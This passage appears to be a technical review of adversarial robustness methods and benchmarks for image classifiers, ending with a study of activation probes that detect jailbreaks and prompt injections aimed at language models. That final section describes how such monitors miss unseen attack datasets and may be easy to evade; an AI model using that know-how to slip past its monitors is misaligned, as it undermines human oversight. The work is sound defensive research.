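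A developer can also reuse an encoder that someone else has trained adversarially. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues first tested which parts of a network make it robust. They started with a 17-block network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, that had 45.84% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at L∞ 8/255. They then reset the last blocks and retrained them on clean images only. Robust accuracy stayed at about 46% when they retrained just the last block, but fell almost to zero when they retrained many blocks. The robustness therefore came mainly from the features, and a final layer trained on clean images was enough to preserve it.

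Next they moved frozen encoders to new datasets and trained a new linear head on clean images. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. For comparison, the last column shows a whole network trained adversarially on the new dataset.

| Encoder's dataset → new dataset | L∞ budget | Ordinary encoder | Robust encoder | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.1% / 0.0% | 72.1% / 17.7% | 87.3% / 45.8% |
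| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.5% / 0.0% | 88.3% / 22.7% | 82.0% / 53.1% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.8% / 0.1% | 68.9% / 15.2% | 59.9% / 29.5% |

The new heads were trained without attacked images, so all their robustness came from the encoder. The same change in pixels shifts a robust encoder's features less, so even an ordinary head can still classify some attacked images correctly. The new heads reached roughly 40% to 50% of the robustness that full adversarial training achieved. With the ImageNet encoders, however, clean accuracy was six to nine points higher than after full adversarial training.

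A new classifier head gets more robustness from an encoder when its task is similar to the one the encoder was trained on. Shafahi and colleagues trained an encoder on half the classes of CIFAR-100. A new head for the same classes reached 25.2% robust accuracy, and a head for the other classes reached 15.9%. The better training method also depends on the amount of data. With only a few labelled images per class, a head trained on clean images on top of a robust encoder had higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training on the new data. With up to 250 images per class, fine-tuning on attacked images gave more robustness but took about three times the computation.

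Updating the encoder on clean images improves clean accuracy but can erase the robustness. To limit this, Shafahi and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original robust features:

L(h(φ(z)), y) + λ · ‖φ(z) − φ₀(z)‖₂

Here φ₀ is the original robust encoder and φ is the version being trained. The developer can compute φ₀(z) once per image and store it. In a transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, training with almost no penalty gave 89.1% clean accuracy but only 0.6% robust accuracy. Training with λ = 0.005 gave 79.4% and 17.6%, which is seven points more clean accuracy than the frozen encoder, with practically the same robustness. All these tests used the L∞ attacks that the source encoder was trained to resist, so they don't measure resistance to other kinds of change.

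### An adapter trained on perturbed features

The method of Wu and colleagues runs the training attack inside the network. They start from a finished classifier, the backbone, freeze it, and insert a small trainable module called an adapter between two of its layers. Training goes as follows:

1. Pass an image through the first three layers of the backbone.
2. Run ten steps of PGD on the resulting features, with a step size proportional to their average magnitude.
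3. Pass both the clean and the attacked features to the fourth layer, where the adapter splits each of them into two parts.
4. Train the first part to predict the correct label. Train the second part to predict the wrong label that the attack produced in the backbone.
5. Pull the first part of the attacked features towards the first part of the clean ones, and push it away from the second parts.

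After training, the developer keeps only the module that computes the first part. A training batch took 0.444 seconds, compared with 1.862 seconds for ordinary PGD training on pixels.

Wu and colleagues tested the adapter on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 1 in L2. The attacker had full access to the backbone and the adapter.

| Backbone | Adapter | Clean accuracy | Robust, L∞ | Robust, L2 |
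|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | yes | 93.8% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| PGD training | no | 85.7% | 48.4% | 21.9% |
| PGD training | yes | 84.1% | 51.6% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial training with generated images | no | 92.9% | 67.9% | 31.1% |
| Adversarial training with generated images | yes | 92.1% | 72.2% | 40.1% |

The adapter provides almost no robustness on an ordinary backbone, so training on features did not make up for a fragile encoder. On the strongest backbone, it adds nine points against L2 attacks, although neither the backbone nor the adapter was trained on them. This is fairly good evidence that feature-space training can extend an encoder's existing robustness.

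Wu and colleagues report larger gains against the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which optimises a different loss from PGD. The strongest backbone's accuracy under CW rose from 5.4% to 33.4%. These gains are harder to trust because CW evidently missed many harmful changes to the images. The ordinary backbone with an adapter correctly classified 22.9% of images under CW but only 2.9% under AutoAttack.

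The paper reports its highest scores against a weaker attacker, who can attack the public backbone but cannot see the adapter. Against this attacker, the ordinary backbone with its adapter keeps 92.8% accuracy under L∞ AutoAttack, compared with 2.5% when the attacker knows everything. Wu and colleagues suggest encrypting the adapter to keep it secret. The defence then depends on secrecy, as in Pulfer and colleagues' experiment with secret vectors, and an attacker might train a substitute adapter to attack instead.

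Robustness also depends heavily on the layer and budget. With this weaker attacker, Wu and colleagues compared similar relative budgets at different depths. An adapter trained on attacked images reached 93.8% under L∞ AutoAttack, while one trained on attacked third-layer features reached 37.8%. Against ReColor, an unseen attack that shifts an image's colours, the scores were 77.8% and 29.2%. The 92.8% result also used third-layer features, but with a budget that Wu and colleagues had chosen for that layer by trial. Unlike a pixel budget such as 8/255, a feature budget can't be judged by looking at the image, so a developer has to find it by testing against pixel attacks.

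### Choosing an encoder and deciding what to train

Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*. They combined 40 pretrained encoders with two training objectives (standard adversarial training and TRADES) and three ways of adapting the encoder to a new task. They trained every combination on each of six small image datasets, producing 1,440 classifiers.

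All the training attacks changed each pixel by at most 4/255 (an L∞ budget). The tests used clean images, AutoAttack with L∞, L2 and L1 budgets, and common corruptions such as blur, noise and snow. Heuillet and colleagues chose learning rates and similar settings using the training objective on validation data, so neither training nor tuning used L1 or L2 attacks. The training images included random changes in brightness and contrast, so the corruptions were not entirely new.

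The score is the sum of accuracies over five kinds of test and six datasets, so the maximum is 30. The table shows the best score for each way of adapting the encoder.

| What the developer trains | Best score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and head, 50 epochs | 19.79 | 66% |
| Linear head on a frozen encoder, 50 epochs | 9.13 | 30% |
| Encoder and head, 5 epochs | 7.73 | 26% |

Training the whole network for 50 epochs gave more than twice the best score achieved with a frozen encoder, although the paper gives the difference as 53%. Even the frozen encoder's low score overstates its resistance to deliberate attacks, because clean images and common corruptions account for up to 12 of the 30 points. A classifier that failed every deliberate attack could in principle score 12.

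When the encoder was frozen, whether it had already been adversarially trained mattered most. Heuillet and colleagues ranked the classifiers on each test and combined the ranks, and classifiers with adversarially trained, or robust, encoders took the first eight places. For DeiT-small, a medium-sized image transformer, the robust version had a total score of 9.13 under standard adversarial training, and the ordinary version 1.71. Unlike Shafahi and colleagues, Heuillet and colleagues trained the heads on attacked images, so attacking pixels in training did not make up for an ordinary encoder. But with the larger ConvNeXt-base and TRADES, the ordinary version scored higher, 5.60 against 3.39.

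With 50 epochs of full training, the ranking changed. A ConvNeXt-base with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-22k, a large labelled dataset, came first after adversarial training with TRADES. The best adversarially pretrained encoder came ninth. A developer who can update the whole network therefore doesn't need to start with a robust encoder, and may do better with one pretrained on more data.

On two of the six datasets, one of object photographs and the other of satellite images, the best classifiers stayed above 80% accuracy on every kind of test, including L1 attacks. Classifiers that did well on one kind of test also tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. The best classifiers' scores are probably somewhat too high, because Heuillet and colleagues picked the best of 80 combinations using the same tests they report. The encoders had between 5 and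 90 million parameters, far fewer than DINOv3's 7 billion, so the ranking may not hold for the largest encoders.

Ngnawe, Heuillet and Sahoo (2026) found in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that adversarial training can adapt poorly to a new task when it starts from an ordinary encoder. They prevented this across six pretrained models and five datasets by varying the attack budget ε during training instead of fixing it from the start.

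### Filters that hide the gradient

A developer can try to clean each image z before classification instead of retraining the classifier. A filter g might remove noise, compress the image or reconstruct it with a second neural network. The system then computes f(g(z)), where f is the existing classifier, including its encoder and head. The filter works as an extra first step of feature extraction, so it can shrink or enlarge an attacker's change.

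Suppose a filter rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to almost any pixel value leaves the output the same, so the gradient through the filter is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. But raising a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the output from 0.5 to 0.6. The filter has turned a change of 0.02 into one of 0.1, which may make the classifier easier to fool.

This is gradient masking, in which a defence has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow but the harmful inputs still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three forms of it that result from the design of a defence, with a way to attack each:

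- **Missing or wrong gradients** come from steps such as rounding. The attacker runs the real filter in the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Because a cleaned image resembles the original, the approximation can often be g(z) = z. Athalye and colleagues call the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.
- **Random gradients** come from filters that transform each image at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
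- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from filters that run a long optimisation on each image. The attacker searches directly among images that the filter leaves unchanged, which avoids taking a gradient through the optimisation.

In the rounding example, BPDA computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered value 0.5 and applies it to the original pixel. If the gradient points upwards, the attack raises the pixel from 0.54 until the filter's output jumps to 0.6. The forward pass has to use the real filter. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack was far less effective, and it failed completely against one defence.

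They applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, and kept to the perturbation limits stated in the original papers. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. One of the six transformed ImageNet pictures before classification, and its accuracy fell to 0%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, did not rely on masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

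Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that an evaluation has been misled by masking:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on its size fails on some images.
- Random guessing within the budget finds harmful changes that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the attack success rate.

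Each sign shows that the gradient attack has missed something, since it should do at least as well as the weaker alternative. A defence can show none of the five signs and still be unsound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about defences that add random noise inside the network, because researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test.

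Masking can also arise by accident, in a head with no filter. Shafahi and colleagues placed deeper heads on an ordinary frozen ImageNet encoder and trained them on clean CIFAR-100 images. Accuracy under PGD rose from almost zero with no hidden layers to 6.61% with five, although nothing in the training should have made the classifier more robust. They suspected that the deeper head fitted the data so perfectly that its loss became flat, leaving PGD almost no gradient. The CW attack, whose loss doesn't flatten in this way, reduced accuracy to 0.00%. Deeper heads on a robust encoder stayed robust under CW as well. PGD can also fail for reasons other than a flat loss, as Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) showed by attacking the inner features of networks that had resisted PGD at the output.

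### Training the filter against attacks on the whole system

Many filters fail because their developers train them on attacks against the classifier alone. Those attacked images are fixed in advance and don't depend on the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter will instead attack the filter and classifier together, f(g(z)), and produce images of a kind the filter wasn't trained on.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* that an input filter can weaken a robust classifier. They placed three existing filters, APE-G, HGD and NRP, before a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with TRADES. Without a filter, the classifier kept 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at L∞ 8/255. With a filter that the attacker knew about, accuracy fell to between 16% and 19%. In one test, filtering amplified the attack, increasing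 the average L1 distance between the attacked images and the originals from 7.51 to 18.68.

Retraining APE-G and HGD on attacks against the whole system helped but didn't remove the problem. Zhou and colleagues therefore developed a new procedure, JATP. Each training step has three parts:

1. Search within the pixel budget for the image whose features, at an inner layer of the classifier, differ most from those of the clean image. The search runs through the current filter.
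2. Pass the attacked image through the filter and the classifier. Compute a loss that penalises wrong labels, differences from the clean features, and differences between the filtered image and the original.
3. Update the filter and leave the classifier unchanged.

The main version trains only the filter, despite the word "joint" in the paper's title. A variant, JATP′, updates the filter and the classifier together. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the filters carry over to classifiers not used in the filters' training. The table shows the results for one of these classifiers, hardened by the method of Mądry and colleagues. The attacker knew both the filter and the classifier. The new filters' training did not include the FWA attack.

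| Filter | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under FWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 43.3% | 24.4% |
| APE-G | 82.5% | 27.4% | 14.2% |
| HGD | 82.6% | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| NRP | 82.4% | 13.7% | 5.0% |
| JATP | 83.7% | 41.7% | 22.1% |
| JATP′ | 82.5% | 43.9% | 24.9% |

JATP avoids most of the damage that the older filters do, but it doesn't make the classifier more robust than using no filter. On the TRADES classifier, accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.3% with JATP and 44.1% with no filter. JATP′ gained about half a point on this classifier, and on two others its effect ranged from a small loss to a gain of less than one point. A developer who already has an adversarially trained classifier therefore has little reason to add the filter. Zhou and colleagues also attacked the filters with BPDA, which fooled JATP less often than it fooled the older filters, so hidden gradients probably don't explain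 JATP's advantage.

A filter is more useful when the classifier is ordinary and the developer can't change it. Attacking the whole system and updating only the filter is adversarial training in which only the first layers can change. Unlike a new head, the filter acts before the encoder amplifies the attack. Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Robustification of Pre-Trained Classifiers*, trained an image-to-image network this way, with one loss for faithful reconstruction and another for the accuracy of the whole system under attack. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019) describes a similar design that outperformed other filters under strong white-box attacks. In both cases, a filter trained with one classifier also gave some protection to others, so a developer may not need a new filter for every model.

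Norouzzadeh and colleagues compared their adversarially trained filter with denoised smoothing, which gives a provable guarantee. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, clean each copy with a trained denoiser, and take the label the unchanged classifier predicts most often. If that label leads by a large enough margin, no change to the image below a calculated size can alter the result. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the denoiser, and masked gradients can't inflate it because the calculation doesn't rely on any attack. The adversarially trained filter had higher robust accuracy in tests and needed only one pass per image, but it offers no guarantee.

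## How robustness to unseen attacks is measured

Zhou and colleagues tested their filters on one attack absent from training, and Heuillet and colleagues tested their image classifiers on two extra norms and on common corruptions. Results like these depend heavily on which attacks the researchers pick. A held-out attack may closely resemble the training attack, or be so weak that almost any classifier withstands it. Several groups have therefore built benchmarks with fixed sets of test attacks and rules for using them.

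### The hold-out protocol

Suppose a developer has trained an image classifier against PGD at L∞ 8/255 and wants to know how well it resists other attacks. A sound test has six steps:

1. **List everything that training and tuning use.** The list includes attacks that the developer runs only to choose a learning rate or decide when to stop training.
2. **Choose what to hold out.** This can be the search algorithm, the budget, the kind of change or the data source. If the developer changes only one of these at a time, the results will show which one causes a failure.
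3. **Tune on other attacks.** If tuning needs something beyond the training attack, the developer should set aside extra attacks for it and keep them out of the final score.
4. **Match the strength of the attacks.** Image warping and artificial fog have budgets in different units, so equal values of ε mean nothing. One solution is to compare budgets by how well a classifier trained on each attack can resist it.
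5. **Attack the finished system.** The attack should search for changes that fool the classifier under test, including any filter or detector in front of it.
6. **Report the result for each attack, the average and the worst case.**

Worst-case accuracy over several attacks can mean the lowest accuracy under any single attack, or the accuracy when an attacker chooses the most effective attack for each image. Suppose fog fools a classifier on images 1 to 4 of a set of ten, and warping fools it on images 5 to 8. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, so the lowest accuracy is also 60%. An attacker who can choose between fog and warping for each image fools the classifier on eight images, leaving 20% accuracy. Benchmarks usually report the lowest accuracy under any single attack, which is an upper bound on accuracy against an attacker who chooses for each image.

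### ImageNet-UA and the UAR score

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for robustness to unseen attacks. It has six test attacks. L1 changes pixels within an L1 budget, Elastic warps the image, JPEG alters its compressed form, Fog and Snow add weather, and Gabor overlays patterned noise. All six use the classifier's gradient, so the fog, for example, is optimized to do the most harm instead of being added at random. This matters because random versions of the new attacks barely affected classifiers. Developers may train on L∞ and L2 attacks but are asked not to train on the six test attacks.

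The score for one attack is called Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR). It compares the model with networks trained against that very attack, at six budgets:

UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies) / (sum of the six best accuracies from training on the attack)

To get the denominator, Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks against the attack at many budgets and took the best result at each test budget. They published these values, so a developer needs only six evaluations per attack and no extra training. Here is an example with invented numbers:

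| Budget | Model under test | Best network trained on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 80% | 85% |
| 2 | 70% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 78% |
| 4 | 25% | 70% |
| 5 | 10% | 55% |
| 6 (largest) | 5% | 30% |
| Sum | 240 | 400 |

The UAR is 100 × 240/400 = 60. Testing only the two smallest budgets would have given a score of 90, and testing only the two largest would have given 18. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a post announcing the research, warns that a narrow range of budgets can reverse the conclusions. For example, Kang and colleagues found that a network trained on L2 attacks seemed to resist Elastic well until they raised the budget.

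The range of budgets for each attack starts at the largest ε at which a network trained on the attack still does about as well as an ordinary network on clean images. It ends where a trained network's accuracy drops below 25% or the images start to confuse people. Six budgets were chosen within that range to make each attack about as hard as the L∞ attack.

A UAR of 100 means only that the model does as well as one trained on the attack. If the model trained on the attack gets 30% accuracy at some budget, a model that matches it still misclassifies 70% of the images. A score can also exceed 100, for instance if the model under test is much larger than a ResNet-50.

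Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 classes of ImageNet. The table shows some of their results, with budgets in steps of the 0–255 colour scale.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | UAR against L∞ | Mean UAR over the six test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
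| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Choosing the training budget by L∞ score would lead to a budget of 16, which scores about five points lower on the held-out attacks than a budget of 4. L2 training did better on the held-out attacks than L∞ training did at any budget. Even the best mean score was only about half that of networks trained on each attack.

### How the benchmark changed

The 2019 announcement suggested four attacks as a starting point. Kang and colleagues followed with a version that used six. In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper under the same title with different attacks and a different score, so results from different versions are not comparable.

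| | Kang and colleagues | Kaufmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 100 ImageNet classes | full ImageNet |
| Attacks in the score | L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow, Gabor | Elastic, JPEG, Snow, Gabor, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel |
| Budgets | six per attack | three per attack, with the medium one in the main score |
| Score | accuracy relative to networks trained on the attack | plain average accuracy |

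Wood overlays a pattern of rings, Glitch shifts the colours in horizontal bars, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, and Pixel makes parts of the image blocky. Kaufmann and colleagues also provide eleven other attacks for tuning, including Fog. Developers may not use the eight test attacks to build a defence, and the defence must let the attacker compute gradients.

The new score, UA2, is easier to calculate and understand, but it no longer adjusts for the difficulty of each attack. An accuracy of 30% counts the same whether a network trained on the attack would reach 32% or 90%.

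The table shows results for six models. The lowest accuracy comes from Kaufmann and colleagues' separate scores for each attack.

| Model | Clean | L∞ 4/255 | Average of eight | Lowest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% (Snow) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) |
| ViT-base, trained on L∞ 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% (Kaleidoscope) |
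| ConvNeXt-base, trained on L∞ 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 with ε = 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% (JPEG, Kaleidoscope) |

DINOv2 had the best average without any adversarial training, although the paper elsewhere gives its L∞ accuracy as 27.7%. Robustness to L∞ attacks did not predict the ranking well. The ordinary ConvNeXt-V2-large misclassified every image under the L∞ attack, but came within about three points of the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base on the held-out attacks.

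The separate scores also suggest that some held-out attacks are much closer to the training attack than others. The ordinary ConvNeXt-V2-large scored 0.0% under both L∞ and JPEG, while the two larger L∞-trained networks scored 39.0% and 52.6% under JPEG. Under Kaleidoscope, the ordinary network scored 16.1% and the same two L∞-trained networks scored only 2.5% and 8.1%. JPEG therefore behaves much like another small pixel attack, and a benchmark with many such attacks would make L∞ training look better than it is.

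### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* uses the smaller images of CIFAR-10 and tests more combinations of attack type and strength. It covers nine types at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 attacks. The types include L1, L2 and L∞ changes, colour shifts, two kinds of warping, two JPEG attacks, and attacks whose size is measured by a network's estimate of how different the original and altered images look. Like ImageNet-UA, the benchmark excludes defences that mask gradients.

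Its main score, the competitiveness ratio, is close to UAR. For each attack, it divides the model's accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 network trained on the same attack:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × (model's accuracy) / (accuracy of the network trained on the attack)

The benchmark then reports both the average and the lowest ratio over all 180 attacks. In the invented example above, the six ratios average 52 and the lowest is 17, compared with a UAR of 60. UAR is higher because it sums the accuracies before dividing, which gives more weight to small budgets, where most models do well.

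A second measure, the stability constant, tests whether robustness drops suddenly when the attack changes a little. It compares each attack used in training with other attacks of nearly equal difficulty, where difficulty is the error rate of a ResNet-18 trained on the attack. For each pair within three percentage points of difficulty, it calculates

(difference in the model's accuracy) / (difference in difficulty)

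and the stability constant is the largest result. Suppose the specialised networks have error rates of 40% and 42% against two attacks, and the model's accuracy is 55% against the first and 35% against the second. The result is 20/2 = 10, which means that a slightly harder attack caused a much larger drop.

The stability constant is hard to interpret because it divides by a difference in difficulty that can be tiny. If that difference is only 0.01 points, a 20-point drop in accuracy gives a constant of 2,000. The three defences with the best average ratios had constants of about 1,901, 458 and 1,494. Another defence had a constant of 1.75, but it used less than 1% of the test attacks in training, so the calculation compared far fewer pairs.

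In 2023, the best average competitiveness ratio among 16 defences was 67.76, and the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. Since the specialised network can't exceed 100% accuracy, a ratio of 3.30 means the defence classified at most 3.3% of the images correctly under the attack that gave that ratio. Random guessing among ten classes would get 10%, so every defence did worse than chance against at least one attack. None had trained on all the test attacks, and the defence with the best average ratio had trained on about 9% of them.

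The average and worst-case scores favoured different defences. The defence with the best average score had 88.9% clean accuracy, while the three with the best worst-case scores had only about 72%. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio, because resistance to elastic warping fell. A developer using only the average to decide when to stop training would have missed this. Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest to resist, and the best defence against elastic warping reached an average ratio of only 38.

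The worst-case score takes the minimum over budgets as well as types, so it depends on the largest budgets in the benchmark. A defence could fail at those budgets and still work well against smaller changes. The 2023 result also covers only the 16 defences tested. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, still reported little theoretical understanding of which unforeseen attacks a defence will withstand. It added that most research in this area concerns changes too small to see, although real attackers can also make visible ones.

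### Holding out whole datasets

Monitors of language models need a similar test for new data. For *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that a model reads while doing a task. Fomin trained logistic regression probes, which are linear heads, on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. The probes used the final layer's activations at the end of the user's message.

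The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher shuffles all the prompts, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this with each part as the test set, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two very similar datasets for this test, leaving 17.

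The AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. AUC is the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. AUC also fell with other language models, from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 for Qwen-3.5-4B, and from 0.998 to 0.829 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a dataset used in training with accuracy on a dataset left out of training. The two accuracies are measured on different samples of prompts.

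| Dataset | Main content | Familiar dataset | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | jailbreaks and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | jailbreaks and benign prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | manipulated context and benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | attempts to override instructions, and benign prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

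The size of the drop was hard to predict, even for similar attacks. With each dataset held out in turn, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them.

Part of the fall in AUC could come from how Fomin calculated it. Many datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so AUC can't be calculated for each one separately, and Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 probes. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, pooling can rank benign prompts above malicious ones. But this can't explain the drops in accuracy within single datasets.

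The held-out scores may also be slightly too high. For the other language models, Fomin chose the layer and token position by their held-out accuracy, which breaks the rule against tuning on held-out data. Also, 10.5% of prompts, all benign, had exact duplicates in other datasets, so some test prompts also appeared in training.

### Shortcut features

Fomin suspected that the probes had partly learned to recognise datasets. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so anything that identifies one of these 11 also reveals the label. For example, a probe could learn that text formatted like an Enron email is harmless. To check whether this was possible, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the final layer's activations.

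To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are easier to interpret than single activations, and a classifier trained on them identified the dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin then trained malicious-prompt probes on these features and measured how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset:

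retention = smallest value of (weight with one dataset left out) / (weight with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without Enron and 0.06 without Jayavibhav. Its retention is 0.06/2.0 = 0.03, so nearly all its weight depends on Jayavibhav. Fomin found a feature with a retention of 0.03 when Jayavibhav was left out.

With a cutoff of 0.5, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama probe counted as shortcuts. Eight of them barely distinguished malicious from benign prompts. The other six were much more active on malicious prompts, so a simple check would have missed them, but their weights still fell sharply when one dataset was left out. The share of the 50 features that counted as shortcuts ranged from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

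Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. A feature that correctly detects a kind of attack found in only one dataset will also lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Weight can also move to another feature that carries the same information. When Fomin removed the 14 features, AUC changed by only 0.1 percentage points because other features compensated for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

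Seven standard fixes also failed to close it. Fomin tested the first six on Llama and the last on Gemma.

| Fix | What it does | Change in held-out score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | discourages features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | removes the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting by dataset size | makes prompts from small datasets count more | −1.0 |
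| Weighting by the square root of size | does the same more mildly | −0.5 |
| Weighting by attack category | balances the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | balances malicious and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Removing shortcut features | sets 22 features to zero | +0.7 |

Domain-adversarial training trains the features against a second classifier trained to identify which dataset each example came from. It involves no attacks on prompts, so its failure isn't evidence about adversarial training in the sense of training on worst-case changes.

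Subspace projection, which removes the directions that identify datasets, raised accuracy on one set of email injections by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify datasets also help to identify attacks, and a developer can't delete the information about where a prompt came from without losing some of the information that identifies attacks.

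Even with these drops, the probe compared well with existing safeguards on some attacks. At a threshold where it flagged 3.7% of benign prompts, it caught 53.1% of injections hidden in external material. LlamaGuard, a language model trained to classify unsafe messages, caught 27.4% while flagging 3.0% of benign prompts. LlamaGuard did better on direct harmful requests, catching 97.4% compared with the probe's 64.7%.

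The results also depend on how much the researcher holds out of training. When Fomin held out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets, detection of direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. AdvBench and HarmBench are similar, so training on one had helped detect attacks from the other.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how well a probe handles a shift in data. None of the prompts came from an attacker trying to evade Fomin's probes, and Fomin warns that a probe with a small gap may still be easy to fool. But a large gap is a bad sign, because it means the probe fails on attacks that weren't aimed at it.

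### Detectors trained on some attacks and tested on others

Some classifiers, called detectors, are trained to label an image as clean or attacked, so that a system can reject an attacked image before the main classifier makes a mistake. Researchers often test detectors on attacks that were not used in training. To interpret the results, a reader has to know how much those attacks differed from the ones used in training and whether they were designed to evade the detector.

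Moayeri and Feizi presented a detector called SimCat in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (2021). SimCat is a linear head on a frozen SimCLR image encoder, which produces 2,048 features. Many kinds of attack shift these features by similar distances, so Moayeri and Feizi expected a detector that uses them to generalise.

One study tested detectors on eight attacks on ImageNet images. Detectors trained on 100 examples of one attack averaged 64.7% accuracy on the other seven, where guessing gives 50%. Detectors trained on 20 examples of each of seven attacks averaged 71.1% on the eighth. With five examples of each, or 35 in total, the average was 66.5%, so a variety of attacks helped more than the number of examples.

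Accuracy varied widely between attacks, which the average doesn't show. With 20 examples per training attack, accuracy was 80.1% on a held-out attack called LPA but only 51.1%, close to chance, on the Carlini–Wagner attack. LPA closely resembles PPGD, an attack the detector was trained on. Both limit changes by the same measure of visual similarity, and *MultiRobustBench* counts them as one type. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for very small changes that still fool the classifier, which may be why the detector missed it.

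These eight attacks were designed only to fool an image classifier, not SimCat. Moayeri and Feizi therefore also ran an adaptive attack that tried to fool the classifier and SimCat together, and SimCat caught only 39% of the attacked images. They then retrained SimCat over 20 rounds on new adaptive attacks, which took about 15 minutes because only its linear head changed. This raised detection to 72% and kept ordinary accuracy at about 73%. But the test used the same kind of adaptive attack as the training, so the result shows robustness to a known attack. They did not test the retrained detector against a different adaptive attack.

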